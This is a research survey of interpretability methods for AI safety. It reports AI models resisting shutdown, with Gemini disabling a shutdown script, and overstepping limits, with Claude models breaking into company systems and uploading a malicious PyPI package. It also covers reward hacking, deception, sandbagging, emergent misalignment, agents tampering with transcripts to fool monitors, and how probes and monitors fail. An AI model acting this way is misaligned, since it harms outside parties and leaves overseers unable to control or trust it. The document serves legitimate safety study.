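Long prompts were the main difficulty. A standard linear probe scores every token and takes the average. Suppose a prompt contains 20 tokens about an attack, each scoring 4, and 980 tokens of innocent code, each scoring −1. The average is $(80 - 980)/1000 = -0.9$, so the probe classes the prompt as harmless. Kramár and colleagues therefore calculated a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and used the highest:

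$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is a weight that the probe also learns. In the example, some stretch consists entirely of tokens about the attack, so the highest average is 4. (The probe they selected uses ten sets of these scores and weights.)

They trained this probe on short prompts and tested it on prompts of up to about a million tokens. The table compares it with a standard probe and with two Gemini models prompted to act as detectors.

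| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard linear probe | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

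The selected probe did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash on short and long attacks, but much worse on disguised attacks, in which another model had rewritten the request as part of a story. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to improve computer programs, also designed a probe that worked about equally well overall.

Even a low false-alarm rate can cause trouble because attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, a million requests would include 100 attacks. At the short-prompt rates in the table, the selected probe would catch about 91 of them and also flag about 7,000 harmless requests. A company that blocked every flagged request would mostly block harmless ones and annoy many customers.

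The probe can handle the clear cases and send uncertain ones to a language model. Sending about 8% of the prompts to Flash gave the lowest error. Another combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error ranges overlap. DeepMind has since put probes based on these findings into Gemini.

Anthropic uses a similar arrangement. In January 2026, Hoagy Cunningham, Jerry Wei and colleagues reported combining probes with conventional classifiers to block attempts to get around Claude's safeguards. Their system used a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier design and refused 0.05% of real traffic. Cunningham had previously helped introduce sparse autoencoders to language models.

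These products are the clearest practical success for methods that use a model's internals, but they provide less understanding than the other methods in this section. The probe detects a dangerous request without explaining how Gemini would respond or why. Extending the detectors to other dangers, such as biological weapons, takes new training data and a separate evaluation for each kind of harm, according to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026). The paper covers users with bad intentions, and it is still unknown whether probes would work on a model that deliberately tries to evade them.

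### Whether Claude believed it was in a simulation

In September 2026 Anthropic used internal evidence to investigate harm its own models had done. Several Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and in July Anthropic had concluded that Claude seemed to believe this, a conclusion that the later investigation tested.

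Most of the evidence came from methods that anyone with access to the transcript and the model could use. The researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged this possibility more often but continued much as before. It abandoned its original route to PyPI only when the evidence was unambiguous.

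They then examined activations at the points where the model called its environment simulated, which it did in 234 actions. For 44 of these actions (19%), the natural language autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. A second tool compared the model's activations with those that normally precede a given word. Activations associated with words such as "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation and 8.2% in comparable text.

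The difference on the second tool is small, and the 19% has no such comparison. A description of a "real" payment page may also reflect how the page looks more than what the model believes about it. The evidence from follow-up questions was weaker still. Mythos 5 gave 2,430 answers in which it defended its actions as harmless, and descriptions of 103 of them (4%) consistently suggested that it was rationalising. Anthropic says the descriptions may simply have summarised the text, because the model was writing an argument for continuing.

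The evidence from a second model was slightly better. In 210 answers, the model said it would not attack a real target but then carried on with its task. The descriptions showed a consistent sign of rationalisation in ten of these answers, and in none of the answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped.

Anthropic calls the evidence from Mythos 5's internals inconclusive on its own. It most trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience with them. The company changed its view of the incident and now describes the model's reasoning as biased and its actions as reckless. However, the experiments with transcripts would have supported that conclusion without interpretability. The published investigations of OpenAI's July 2026 incident reportedly relied on transcripts, not the models' internals.

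But transcripts can be misleading. Anthropic checked whether its newer monitoring systems would have caught the incidents. The monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. A monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, however, would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled it too.

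## Safety results from universities and independent groups, 2023 to 2026

Some of the vectors that Anthropic's auditors subtracted from Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from pairs of contrasting prompts. Two years earlier, in *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) had made this kind of contrast into a general approach and tried it on a wide range of safety problems. They worked at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, EleutherAI and seven universities.

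Zou and colleagues studied patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to ideas such as honesty or power, rather than single neurons or circuits. They doubted that circuits could ever fully explain a network, partly because networks often keep working when researchers remove a whole layer.

To find the direction for an emotion such as happiness, for example, a researcher shows the model many texts, asks it to consider how much happiness each contains, and saves the activations. The researcher then takes the differences $d_i$ between pairs of activations and finds the direction along which they are largest:

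$$v = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \sum_i (v \cdot d_i)^2$$

The texts need no labels. If the happier text comes first in one pair and second in another, the differences might be $(2, 1)$ and $(-2, -1)$. Their average is zero, so averaging finds no direction. But both differences lie on the same line, and the formula finds that line because squaring removes the sign.

The team used directions for honesty to raise a model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points over the same model answering unaided. The method also beat earlier ones.

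Apollo Research later used facts from this project's dataset to train probes for deception, and persona vectors rely on a similar contrast. Researchers also studied what inside a model makes it refuse requests, and OpenAI cited that work as a precedent when it investigated a different problem.

### How insecure code led to broad misbehaviour

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers containing insecure code, using data adapted from Hubinger and colleagues' experiment on models that insert vulnerabilities. The fine-tuned model also misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for enslaving humans. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

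The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, which gave them no access to its weights or activations. They suspected that the model had learned a malicious persona from the code, but they could not examine the model's internals to check.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, began by testing how general emergent misalignment was. The researchers trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, such as health and car maintenance, and every dataset caused misalignment. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. A version of GPT-4o without safety training, which outsiders could not obtain, became misaligned to a similar degree.

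They then looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder of 2.1 million features, trained on the activations of GPT-4o's base model. They ran the original and misaligned models on 44 prompts and listed the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most in the misaligned models. They steered GPT-4o with each feature and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving the answers coherent.

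The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, was active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards by giving it a character to play. Adding it made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm.

Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code or give wrong advice can also make it behave badly in other ways. One proposed explanation is that the model learned many characters, including bad ones, from its original training text. On this account, fine-tuning strengthens a bad character because that makes the rewarded behavior more likely, but it also brings out the character's other habits.

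A language model instructed to be wrong had written the bad answers, so the fine-tuned model might have copied that model's attitude. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning, where the model gets only a score. They rewarded it for wrong answers, and it became misaligned too. In its written reasoning, it sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy persona". A score carries little information about character, so the model probably had the persona already.

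### An earlier warning than the behavioural test

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect training examples in different proportions. When only 5% of the examples were incorrect, the toxic persona feature became clearly more active, but the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. Misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect examples for health advice and 75% for code.

This result meets this report's criterion for safety relevance because the feature gave a warning that the simpler test missed. However, the test had only 44 prompts, and a larger one might have caught the change sooner. The researchers also knew which feature to watch because they had already studied fully misaligned models.

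A second experiment gave some support for wider use. GPT-4o trained on 6,000 examples of cheating at coding tasks also scored 0% on the main test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. More specific tests then showed that the cheating model was more deceptive and more likely to remove safety checks.

The sparse autoencoder did better in this project than its 2025 benchmark results would suggest. Wang and colleagues report that they made faster progress with it than with simpler representation engineering methods. They add that the case was fairly easy because they already knew what the misbehaviour was and could reproduce it at will.

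In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported on the features whose activity had fallen most. The largest drop was in a feature most active at the start of the assistant's answer. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model and kept the answers coherent. Subtracting many of the most effective features of this kind from the original model did little harm, so they seem to protect against misalignment without causing it.

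Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that emergent misalignment can arise when a model learns to cheat during the kind of reinforcement learning that companies use.

### What outside groups found in open-weight models

While OpenAI was studying GPT-4o, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues looked for the simplest model that shows the effect. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner and Soligo's group found it in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and stayed coherent 99% of the time.

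They also found that a very small change to the weights was enough. Instead of retraining the whole model, they added to one of its matrices $W$ the product of two lists of numbers, $u$ and $w$. The matrix's output for an input $h$ then becomes

$$W'h = Wh + (w \cdot h)\,u$$

For any input, the change only adds some multiple of $u$, so it is in effect a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. Soligo and colleagues then computed a single direction from one misaligned model's activations. Adding this direction made the original model misaligned, and removing it from many other misaligned models made them better behaved.

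Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues at the University of Bonn repeated OpenAI's method on four open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They used Gemma Scope and other dictionaries that outside researchers had published, so they did not have to train their own. Models trained on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice gave misaligned answers to 17% to 35% of questions, while models trained on good advice from the same fields almost never did.

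Steering Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) with one feature for harmful personas made 62% of its answers misaligned, a higher rate than any of the fine-tuning had produced. That figure comes from 240 answers to eight questions, at the steering strength that worked best. The researchers also steered three of the models with features picked at random from those whose activity had risen after fine-tuning. Even at their best strength, these features produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2% to 5% for features chosen by meaning. Choosing features by meaning therefore helped, although only about a fifth of the chosen features worked at all.

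Vetter and colleagues then asked where the personas come from. Because the models' training data was unpublished, they instead searched a million web documents from an open collection for text that activated the harmful features. They found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on the stories did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The format or phrasing of the data must therefore matter as well as its subject.

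Betley and colleagues needed only a fine-tuning service to discover the problem. OpenAI had the access to inspect a commercial model and compare it with an unreleased version. Groups in several countries used open weights to check the explanation on other models and found exceptions.

### Disputes about the persona explanation

Researchers at the University of Chicago think that talk of personas makes the effect sound more mysterious than it is. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that a fine-tuned model misbehaves most on prompts that resemble its training data. They measured resemblance in the model *before* fine-tuning. If $a$ is the activation for a prompt and $\mu$ is the average activation for the training prompts, the distance is

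$$d = 1 - \frac{a \cdot \mu}{\|a\|\,\|\mu\|}$$

For example, if $\mu$ is $(1, 0)$, a prompt with the activation $(4, 3)$ is at a distance of $1 - 4/5 = 0.2$, and one with $(3, 4)$ is at 0.4. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and how evil the answers were averaged −0.73, so closer prompts tended to get more evil answers. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the layer with the strongest correlation, so a prediction for one prompt would be less accurate.

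The researchers also rewrote training data in a different format while keeping the content, for instance turning bad medical advice into code. This cut misalignment by about half on average. The format also affected the internal misalignment direction. In an OLMo model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

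This result is strong evidence against a single direction shared by all misaligned models. It is weaker evidence against OpenAI's account, in which different datasets activate ten features in different combinations. Wang and colleagues had themselves noticed that insecure code produced the most unusual combination.

Li and colleagues give another argument against the persona account. When they prompted a model to play an evil character, its answers were no worse for prompts close to the training data than for other prompts. Fine-tuning therefore does not switch the whole model to a new character, as a prompt can. But it could still strengthen a persona feature more for some prompts than for others, in which case both accounts would be partly right.

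Other researchers question the measurements. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that fine-tuning a misaligned GPT-4o on fewer than 200 examples of secure code almost completely realigned it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found very fast realignment at first, but traced most of it to a difference in the length of the training answers. When the lengths were equalised, the models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly. The experiments used different models, so they do not show that answer length explains OpenAI's result, but they give a reason to check whether it does.

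The standard test for emergent misalignment has only eight questions, and a language model grades the answers. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) at ETH Zürich built a replacement with 3,202 items on eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. They found that models with nearly the same overall score can misbehave in quite different ways. They consider the cause of emergent misalignment unresolved, because supporters of each explanation have used different data, models and training methods.

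### Persona vectors

In the summer of 2025, *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, by Runjin Chen and colleagues, proposed a simpler way to find directions for character traits. The team's affiliations included Anthropic, UT Austin, UC Berkeley and two independent safety organisations. According to VentureBeat, the work came out of Anthropic's fellows programme.

A *persona vector* is a steering vector for a trait. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a researcher describes the trait in ordinary language. Software then prompts a model to show the trait and to suppress it, and subtracts the mean activations for suppressing it from those for showing it. Chen and colleagues did this for evil, sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) and hallucination (making things up). They used the vectors to predict and control the personality changes that fine-tuning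 causes, including emergent misalignment. Unlike OpenAI's method, theirs needs no dictionary of features, but a researcher has to name the trait in advance.

They also suggested *preventative steering*, which adds the unwanted vector during fine-tuning so that the weights learn to supply less of it. Suppose the training data rewards a value of 3 along the hallucination direction. The weights would normally learn to supply all 3. If the researcher supplies 2 during training, the weights need to learn only 1, and only 1 remains once the researcher removes the vector.

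Chen and Arditi recommended preventative persona steering because it preserved a model's general knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested whether it also affected refusals. They fine-tuned three Qwen and Llama models on data that encourages either hallucination or sycophancy, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

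| Model and trait | Harmful compliance without steering | With the strongest steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, hallucination | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hallucination | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, hallucination | 91.2% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy | 8.2% | 11.9% |

Steering against hallucination greatly reduced harmful compliance, although the models' hallucination rates were still 70% or more. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had probably weakened the models' refusals in the first place, so the reduction is a smaller benefit than it appears. Steering against sycophancy made Llama slightly less safe on this benchmark and slightly safer on another. General knowledge scores stayed within five points throughout and did not reflect any of these changes. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be noise.

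*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) extended the method to 53 traits in open-weight models. MATS and Anthropic fellows also extended it, in research published by Anthropic. They found a direction in several open-weight models that corresponds to behaving like a helpful assistant. OpenAI had found its protective assistant feature in GPT-4o by a different method, which makes both results more believable.

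*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* recomputed trait vectors while models played different characters and found that the same trait had a different direction for each character. A persona vector computed from the normal assistant may therefore be less reliable after the model has taken on another persona, which is when the vector matters most.

### Apollo's probes for deception

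In February 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, including Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, published a probe for detecting deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The researcher gives a model the same factual statement twice, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", once with an instruction to pretend to be honest and once with an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learns to distinguish the two cases using the model's activations.

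The statement is identical in both cases, so the probe cannot succeed by detecting whether it is true. The probe also skips the last five tokens, which in this example leaves little more than "The blue whale is the". It has to rely on the change the prompt makes inside the model, which the researchers interpret as an intention to deceive.

Apollo tested its probe on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, in situations where the model might, for example, hide insider trading or deliberately do badly on a safety test. The probe scored above 0.96 at ranking deceptive responses above honest ones, where guessing would score 0.5. With its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. Apollo still judged it too weak to be a robust defence.

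Natarajan and colleagues, from the research programme LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, tried the recipe on a smaller model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. They also wrote 23 new pairs of prompts, most aimed at a particular type of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. The table shows four of their ten test sets.

| Type of deception | Apollo's prompts | Best new prompts |
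|---|---|---|
| Lying on instruction in a game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Spreading disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Deliberately doing badly on a test | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

A score of 0.374 is worse than guessing, so the probe tended to flag the honest answers. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson who had to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing had known about a software fault. The model told the truth, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive, possibly because the model had departed from its role. The probe also flagged harmless fiction.

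The best new prompts would do worse in practice than their scores suggest, because the researchers picked them after seeing the scores. When they chose the best prompts on half of the data, the same ones came first on the other half 45% of the time, much more often than by chance. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that a company should decide which kind of deception worries it most and build a probe for that.

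In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, a German group (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found similar faults in a wider range of probes. They designed three tests in which the truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, they asked a model for 7 + 6 and told it to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. A probe that had learned to detect disobedience would misclassify both. The group tested eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception, and all eight failed at least one test.

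Von Klinski and colleagues also had three models play characters such as a flat-earther, and many probes failed to flag the false statements. This failure is harder to judge, because a user who asks a model to play a flat-earther isn't deceived when it says the earth is flat. Their own probe passed all three tests, but its training data included answers that break instructions, which gave it an advantage on the formatting test.

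Google DeepMind and Anthropic use probes in their products to detect misuse by people. Deception by the model is harder to detect, because researchers must first establish what the model believes.

### Goodfire's probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking, or cheating on a task, is easier to define than lying. In September 2026 Goodfire studied three of the strongest open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common tests for AI agents. It reported reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and test.

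These rates are alarming, but Goodfire defines reward hacking broadly. Its examples include copying a remembered solution despite being told to solve the problem independently, recognising an evaluation, and reasoning about hidden tests. The last two can precede cheating, but a model can do both and still solve the task honestly.

Goodfire's researchers found the internal signal by subtracting mean activations on simple, artificial coding examples, one of the oldest methods in the field. They then searched internet text for passages that activated it strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests instead of in normal use, and another was about a program that hid information in images so that it could seem to convert maps correctly. Neither is a coding task from the training examples, which is good evidence that the signal represents gaming a measure in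 general.

The natural baseline is a second language model that reads the agent's written reasoning. Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases such a monitor missed, and that they worked well on data outside their training set. Probes also take much less compute to run. Text monitors are also vulnerable to agents that tamper with their own transcripts, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to do.

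Goodfire has a commercial interest in these claims and offers demonstrations of its software on the page that announces the results. However, anyone with enough computing power can check the results, since all three models have public weights. The most useful comparison for a company choosing between monitors would be how many cases each one catches at the same false-alarm rate. Goodfire's work on OpenAI's training runs would be an obvious place to use the probes.

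### Whether results carry over to frontier models

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that findings from small models and simple tasks may not transfer to realistic settings.

Emergent misalignment is the best-tested case. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared models of many sizes after training them on insecure code. Larger models became more misaligned, and size explained 45% of the variation. The effect was largest in DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, followed by GPT-4o. Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed. A university group that studied only these two small models might have concluded that training on insecure code was harmless.

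But in the Bonn experiments, the same Llama model gave misaligned answers 23% to 27% of the time after training on harmful *advice*. So the behaviour occurs across a wide range of model sizes, although data that triggers it in a large model may not trigger it in a small one. The internal explanation also held fairly well across models, since researchers found persona features in GPT-4o and in all three families of open-weight models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, however, so even OpenAI's study does not show that the best models of late 2026 work the same way.

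Deception probes have transferred less well. Apollo's method scored above 0.96 on Llama but close to chance on Gemma when the model was deliberately doing badly on a test. If performance can differ this much between two open-weight models, a good result on one is weak evidence that the method would work on a closed model.

*AgentDecept* (2026) tried to get around the problem by recording what Google's Gemini did as an agent, replaying the transcripts through the open-weight model GLM-4.7-Flash, and applying probes to GLM's activations. For falsification, the probe scored 0.979 at ranking deceptive runs above honest ones. But with the threshold set to flag 2% of innocent turns, it caught only 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. Even 2% per turn is high for an agent, because a harmless run of 50 turns would trigger at least one false alarm 64% of the time if false alarms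 were independent.

This method also lacks the main advantage of examining a model's internals. GLM processes only Gemini's text and actions, so GLM's activations can show that a transcript looks dishonest, but not what Gemini computed and left out of its text.

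## Whether the research agendas have converged, December 2025 to December 2026

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He envisioned something like a brain scan that would reveal whether a model tended to lie or seek power. He expected a reliable scan within five to ten years at the current pace, but he thought the field had to move faster because extremely capable AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027.

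Amodei's goal was practical, but Anthropic pursued it through ambitious interpretability. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), its interpretability team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how the components interact. By December 2026, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had shifted their main effort away from this approach.

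### Why Google DeepMind changed course

Google DeepMind announced its change first. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that their team had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and would instead work on specific problems that stand in the way of a safe transition to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work).

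Part of the reason was that researchers could study behaviour they had previously only speculated about. By 2025, models recognised when they were being tested, cheated on tasks and sometimes resisted being shut down.

The team was also disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own. Larger dictionaries kept revealing concepts that smaller ones lacked, but a large reconstruction error remained. Networks often compensate when a researcher disables one part, which makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. Modern models also write long chains of reasoning, choose tokens partly at random and use tools, so an attribution graph that explains the single token "Austin" covers very little of what such a model does.

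Nanda and colleagues call ambitious work one bet among several. They don't say it should stop, but they argue that the next researcher to join the field would probably achieve more with a pragmatic approach.

### Standing in for future models

Researchers cannot test methods on models that don't exist yet, so the DeepMind team uses *proxy tasks*, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for goals concerning future ones.

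Two MATS fellows, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, studied how to control what a model learns when its training data contains a misleading cue that nobody can remove. In their task, every training example contained such a cue, and they had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. After several failures, they succeeded by removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during fine-tuning. This method could also prevent emergent misalignment.

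A proxy task can test an explanation too. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, also at MATS, wanted to know what a model learns when developers train it to reason at length. They compared a reasoning model with its base model, token by token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the probabilities that the reasoning model and the base model give to token $x$. If both models make the same prediction, $D$ is zero. If the reasoning model gives "Wait" a probability of 60% and the base model gives it 5%, then (treating all other tokens as one) $D$ is $0.6 \ln 12 + 0.4 \ln 0.42 \approx 1.14$.

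The base and reasoning models agreed on most tokens. The large differences were mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders. When the base model continued from "Wait", it reconsidered fairly well, so it may already have had the skill but not used it at the right times.

To test this, the fellows built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model was used only to determine when to apply a steering vector that made the base model backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The fellows had started from curiosity and devised this test afterwards. Nanda and colleagues accept that order of work, but they advise researchers to review a project after about two weeks and drop it if they can't find such a test.

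Proxy tasks can mislead. A lie detector that only flags a model writing "I should lie now" might score well on a benchmark and miss any competent deception. Researchers also disagree about which models to use. The DeepMind team prefers problems that arise naturally in current models. It is wary of small models such as GPT-2 and of models with planted faults, because their quirks may not generalise.

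One commenter argued for planting faults in the models researchers study. Researchers can sometimes extract a model's secrets by writing the start of its answer, such as "My secret plan is", and letting it continue. A smarter model may recognise this trick, so success on today's models, which don't, may be misleading. Researchers could prepare now by training a model to recognise it. A DeepMind author replied that such a model is useful for answering one specific question but poorly suited to open-ended exploration.

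### Trying simple methods first

Nanda and colleagues recommend starting with prompts, probes, steering vectors and the model's written reasoning, and developing a new method only when these fail. Their best example is an investigation that did not require looking at activations.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had a series of maths problems to solve in a computer terminal. Before it had finished them all, it learned that it would be shut down when it requested the next one. It could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did, even when the prompt included the words "please let us shut you down". This looked like an instinct for self-preservation.

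The researchers read Gemini's written reasoning and found confusion about which instruction took priority. Gemini could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and it sometimes prioritized the problems. When the researchers added an instruction that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied.

This is good evidence that the conflicting instructions caused the behaviour in Gemini, though they may not explain it in every model. Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even after the same clarification. The DeepMind team could only speculate about why, because it had no access to those models' internals.

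The team concedes that much of its work is no longer mechanistic interpretability. It sorts research by whether the work uses a model's internals and whether it aims to explain behaviour. The table includes examples of research that does only one of these.

| | Explains behaviour | Has another purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Uses activations or weights | Circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Probes that detect cyberattack requests to Gemini |
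| Uses only prompts and outputs | The shutdown investigation | Ordinary fine-tuning |

The team used to focus on the top left cell, but its focus now includes every cell except the bottom right. Anthropic's work steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 against evaluation awareness belongs in the top right. Nanda and colleagues admire it partly because the researchers found a weakness in the model's tests without needing to understand the model fully.

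### Anthropic's priorities a year later

On 3 December 2026 Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. The interpretability team now gives more weight to work it expects to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It looks for misaligned behaviour that models do not put into words and traces unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues basic science on how models think and generalise from training, but no longer only at the level of components and circuits.

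Eighteen months from the announcement is June 2028, so the near-term plan now covers Amodei's target year. Results so far are well short of his goal. Without the training data, Anthropic's agent still failed most of its attempts at the auditing game.

Lindsey's reasons include a worry about the simple methods that DeepMind recommends. The shutdown investigation was easy because Gemini wrote down its confusion. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this trend continues, reading a model's text will reveal less of what it computes.

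The two teams' positions are compatible. DeepMind recommends other methods when simple ones fail, and Lindsey expects the simple ones to fail more often. Anthropic also has an immediate use for anything that shows what a model was computing when it acted, because it has to explain incidents such as its models' break-ins.

The teams do differ in how they work. Nanda and colleagues report that Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research, and is wary of focusing too much on them. One project Lindsey supervised at MATS, led by Christina Lu, started with the vague question "What is the Assistant?" The group experimented for a month or two before it found the direction for assistant-like behaviour, and only then asked whether strengthening that direction made a model harder to manipulate. Choosing a proxy task at the start might have been unproductive.

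DeepMind's team praises this work but doesn't think most researchers should copy the method. Lindsey's group is often among the first to examine a new frontier model and can read records of its training, so almost any exploration is likely to turn up something new, whereas a student exploring an old open-weight model is less likely to find anything new.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI replied to the pragmatic turn within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He compares full understanding to a debugger, which lets a programmer watch a program's internal values as it runs. Programmers with a debugger may notice several false assumptions at once, instead of printing a few values and piecing together what went wrong. The essay gives Gao's personal opinion, which was not necessarily shared by the rest of OpenAI's interpretability team.

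Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. This matters because AGI will probably differ a lot from current models. Researchers who know only that a steering vector happens to suppress bad behaviour in one model would have no warning that it was about to fail.

Gao proposes two tests in response to the charge that ambitious work has no way to measure progress. The first replaces a model's activations with values predicted from their written explanations and checks whether the model still performs well. Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire later ran a test of this kind on neurons. The second disables everything outside a proposed circuit and checks whether the behaviour remains. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker versions for now.

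How a researcher disables the rest of the model makes a big difference. A common way is to fix each outside activation $a_j$ at its average over some collection of texts $D$:

$$\tilde a_j = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} a_j(x)$$

Suppose a neuron outside the circuit has the value 2 on every prompt for the task and 0 on almost all other text. If $D$ contains only prompts for the task, the average is 2, so the supposedly disabled neuron still contributes to the task. If $D$ is ordinary training text, the average is close to 0, and a circuit that depended on the neuron would fail.

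Gao and colleagues use the stricter average and still find small circuits. Redwood's circuit for completing sentences with "Mary" had 1,664 channels, spread across 26 attention heads with 64 channels each. Gao says his group can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

This is a large improvement, but the group trained new models to have few connections, while Redwood explained an existing model. Neurons picked at random from the new models are also much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. Gao hopes to build a fully interpretable model as good as GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and to use what is learned from it to reach the level of GPT-2. Even a model as good as GPT-2 would be far less capable than a frontier model.

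One reader objected that the goal may be impossible, because a capable model absorbs more detail about the world than any person can hold in their head. Elhage and colleagues had met the same problem in 2021. The reader considered a weaker goal, in which a person only has to answer particular questions about the model, given enough time. But a confident answer would still require ruling out any hidden mechanism elsewhere in the network. The reader asked why the work should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic if researchers settle for answers that are only better supported than before.

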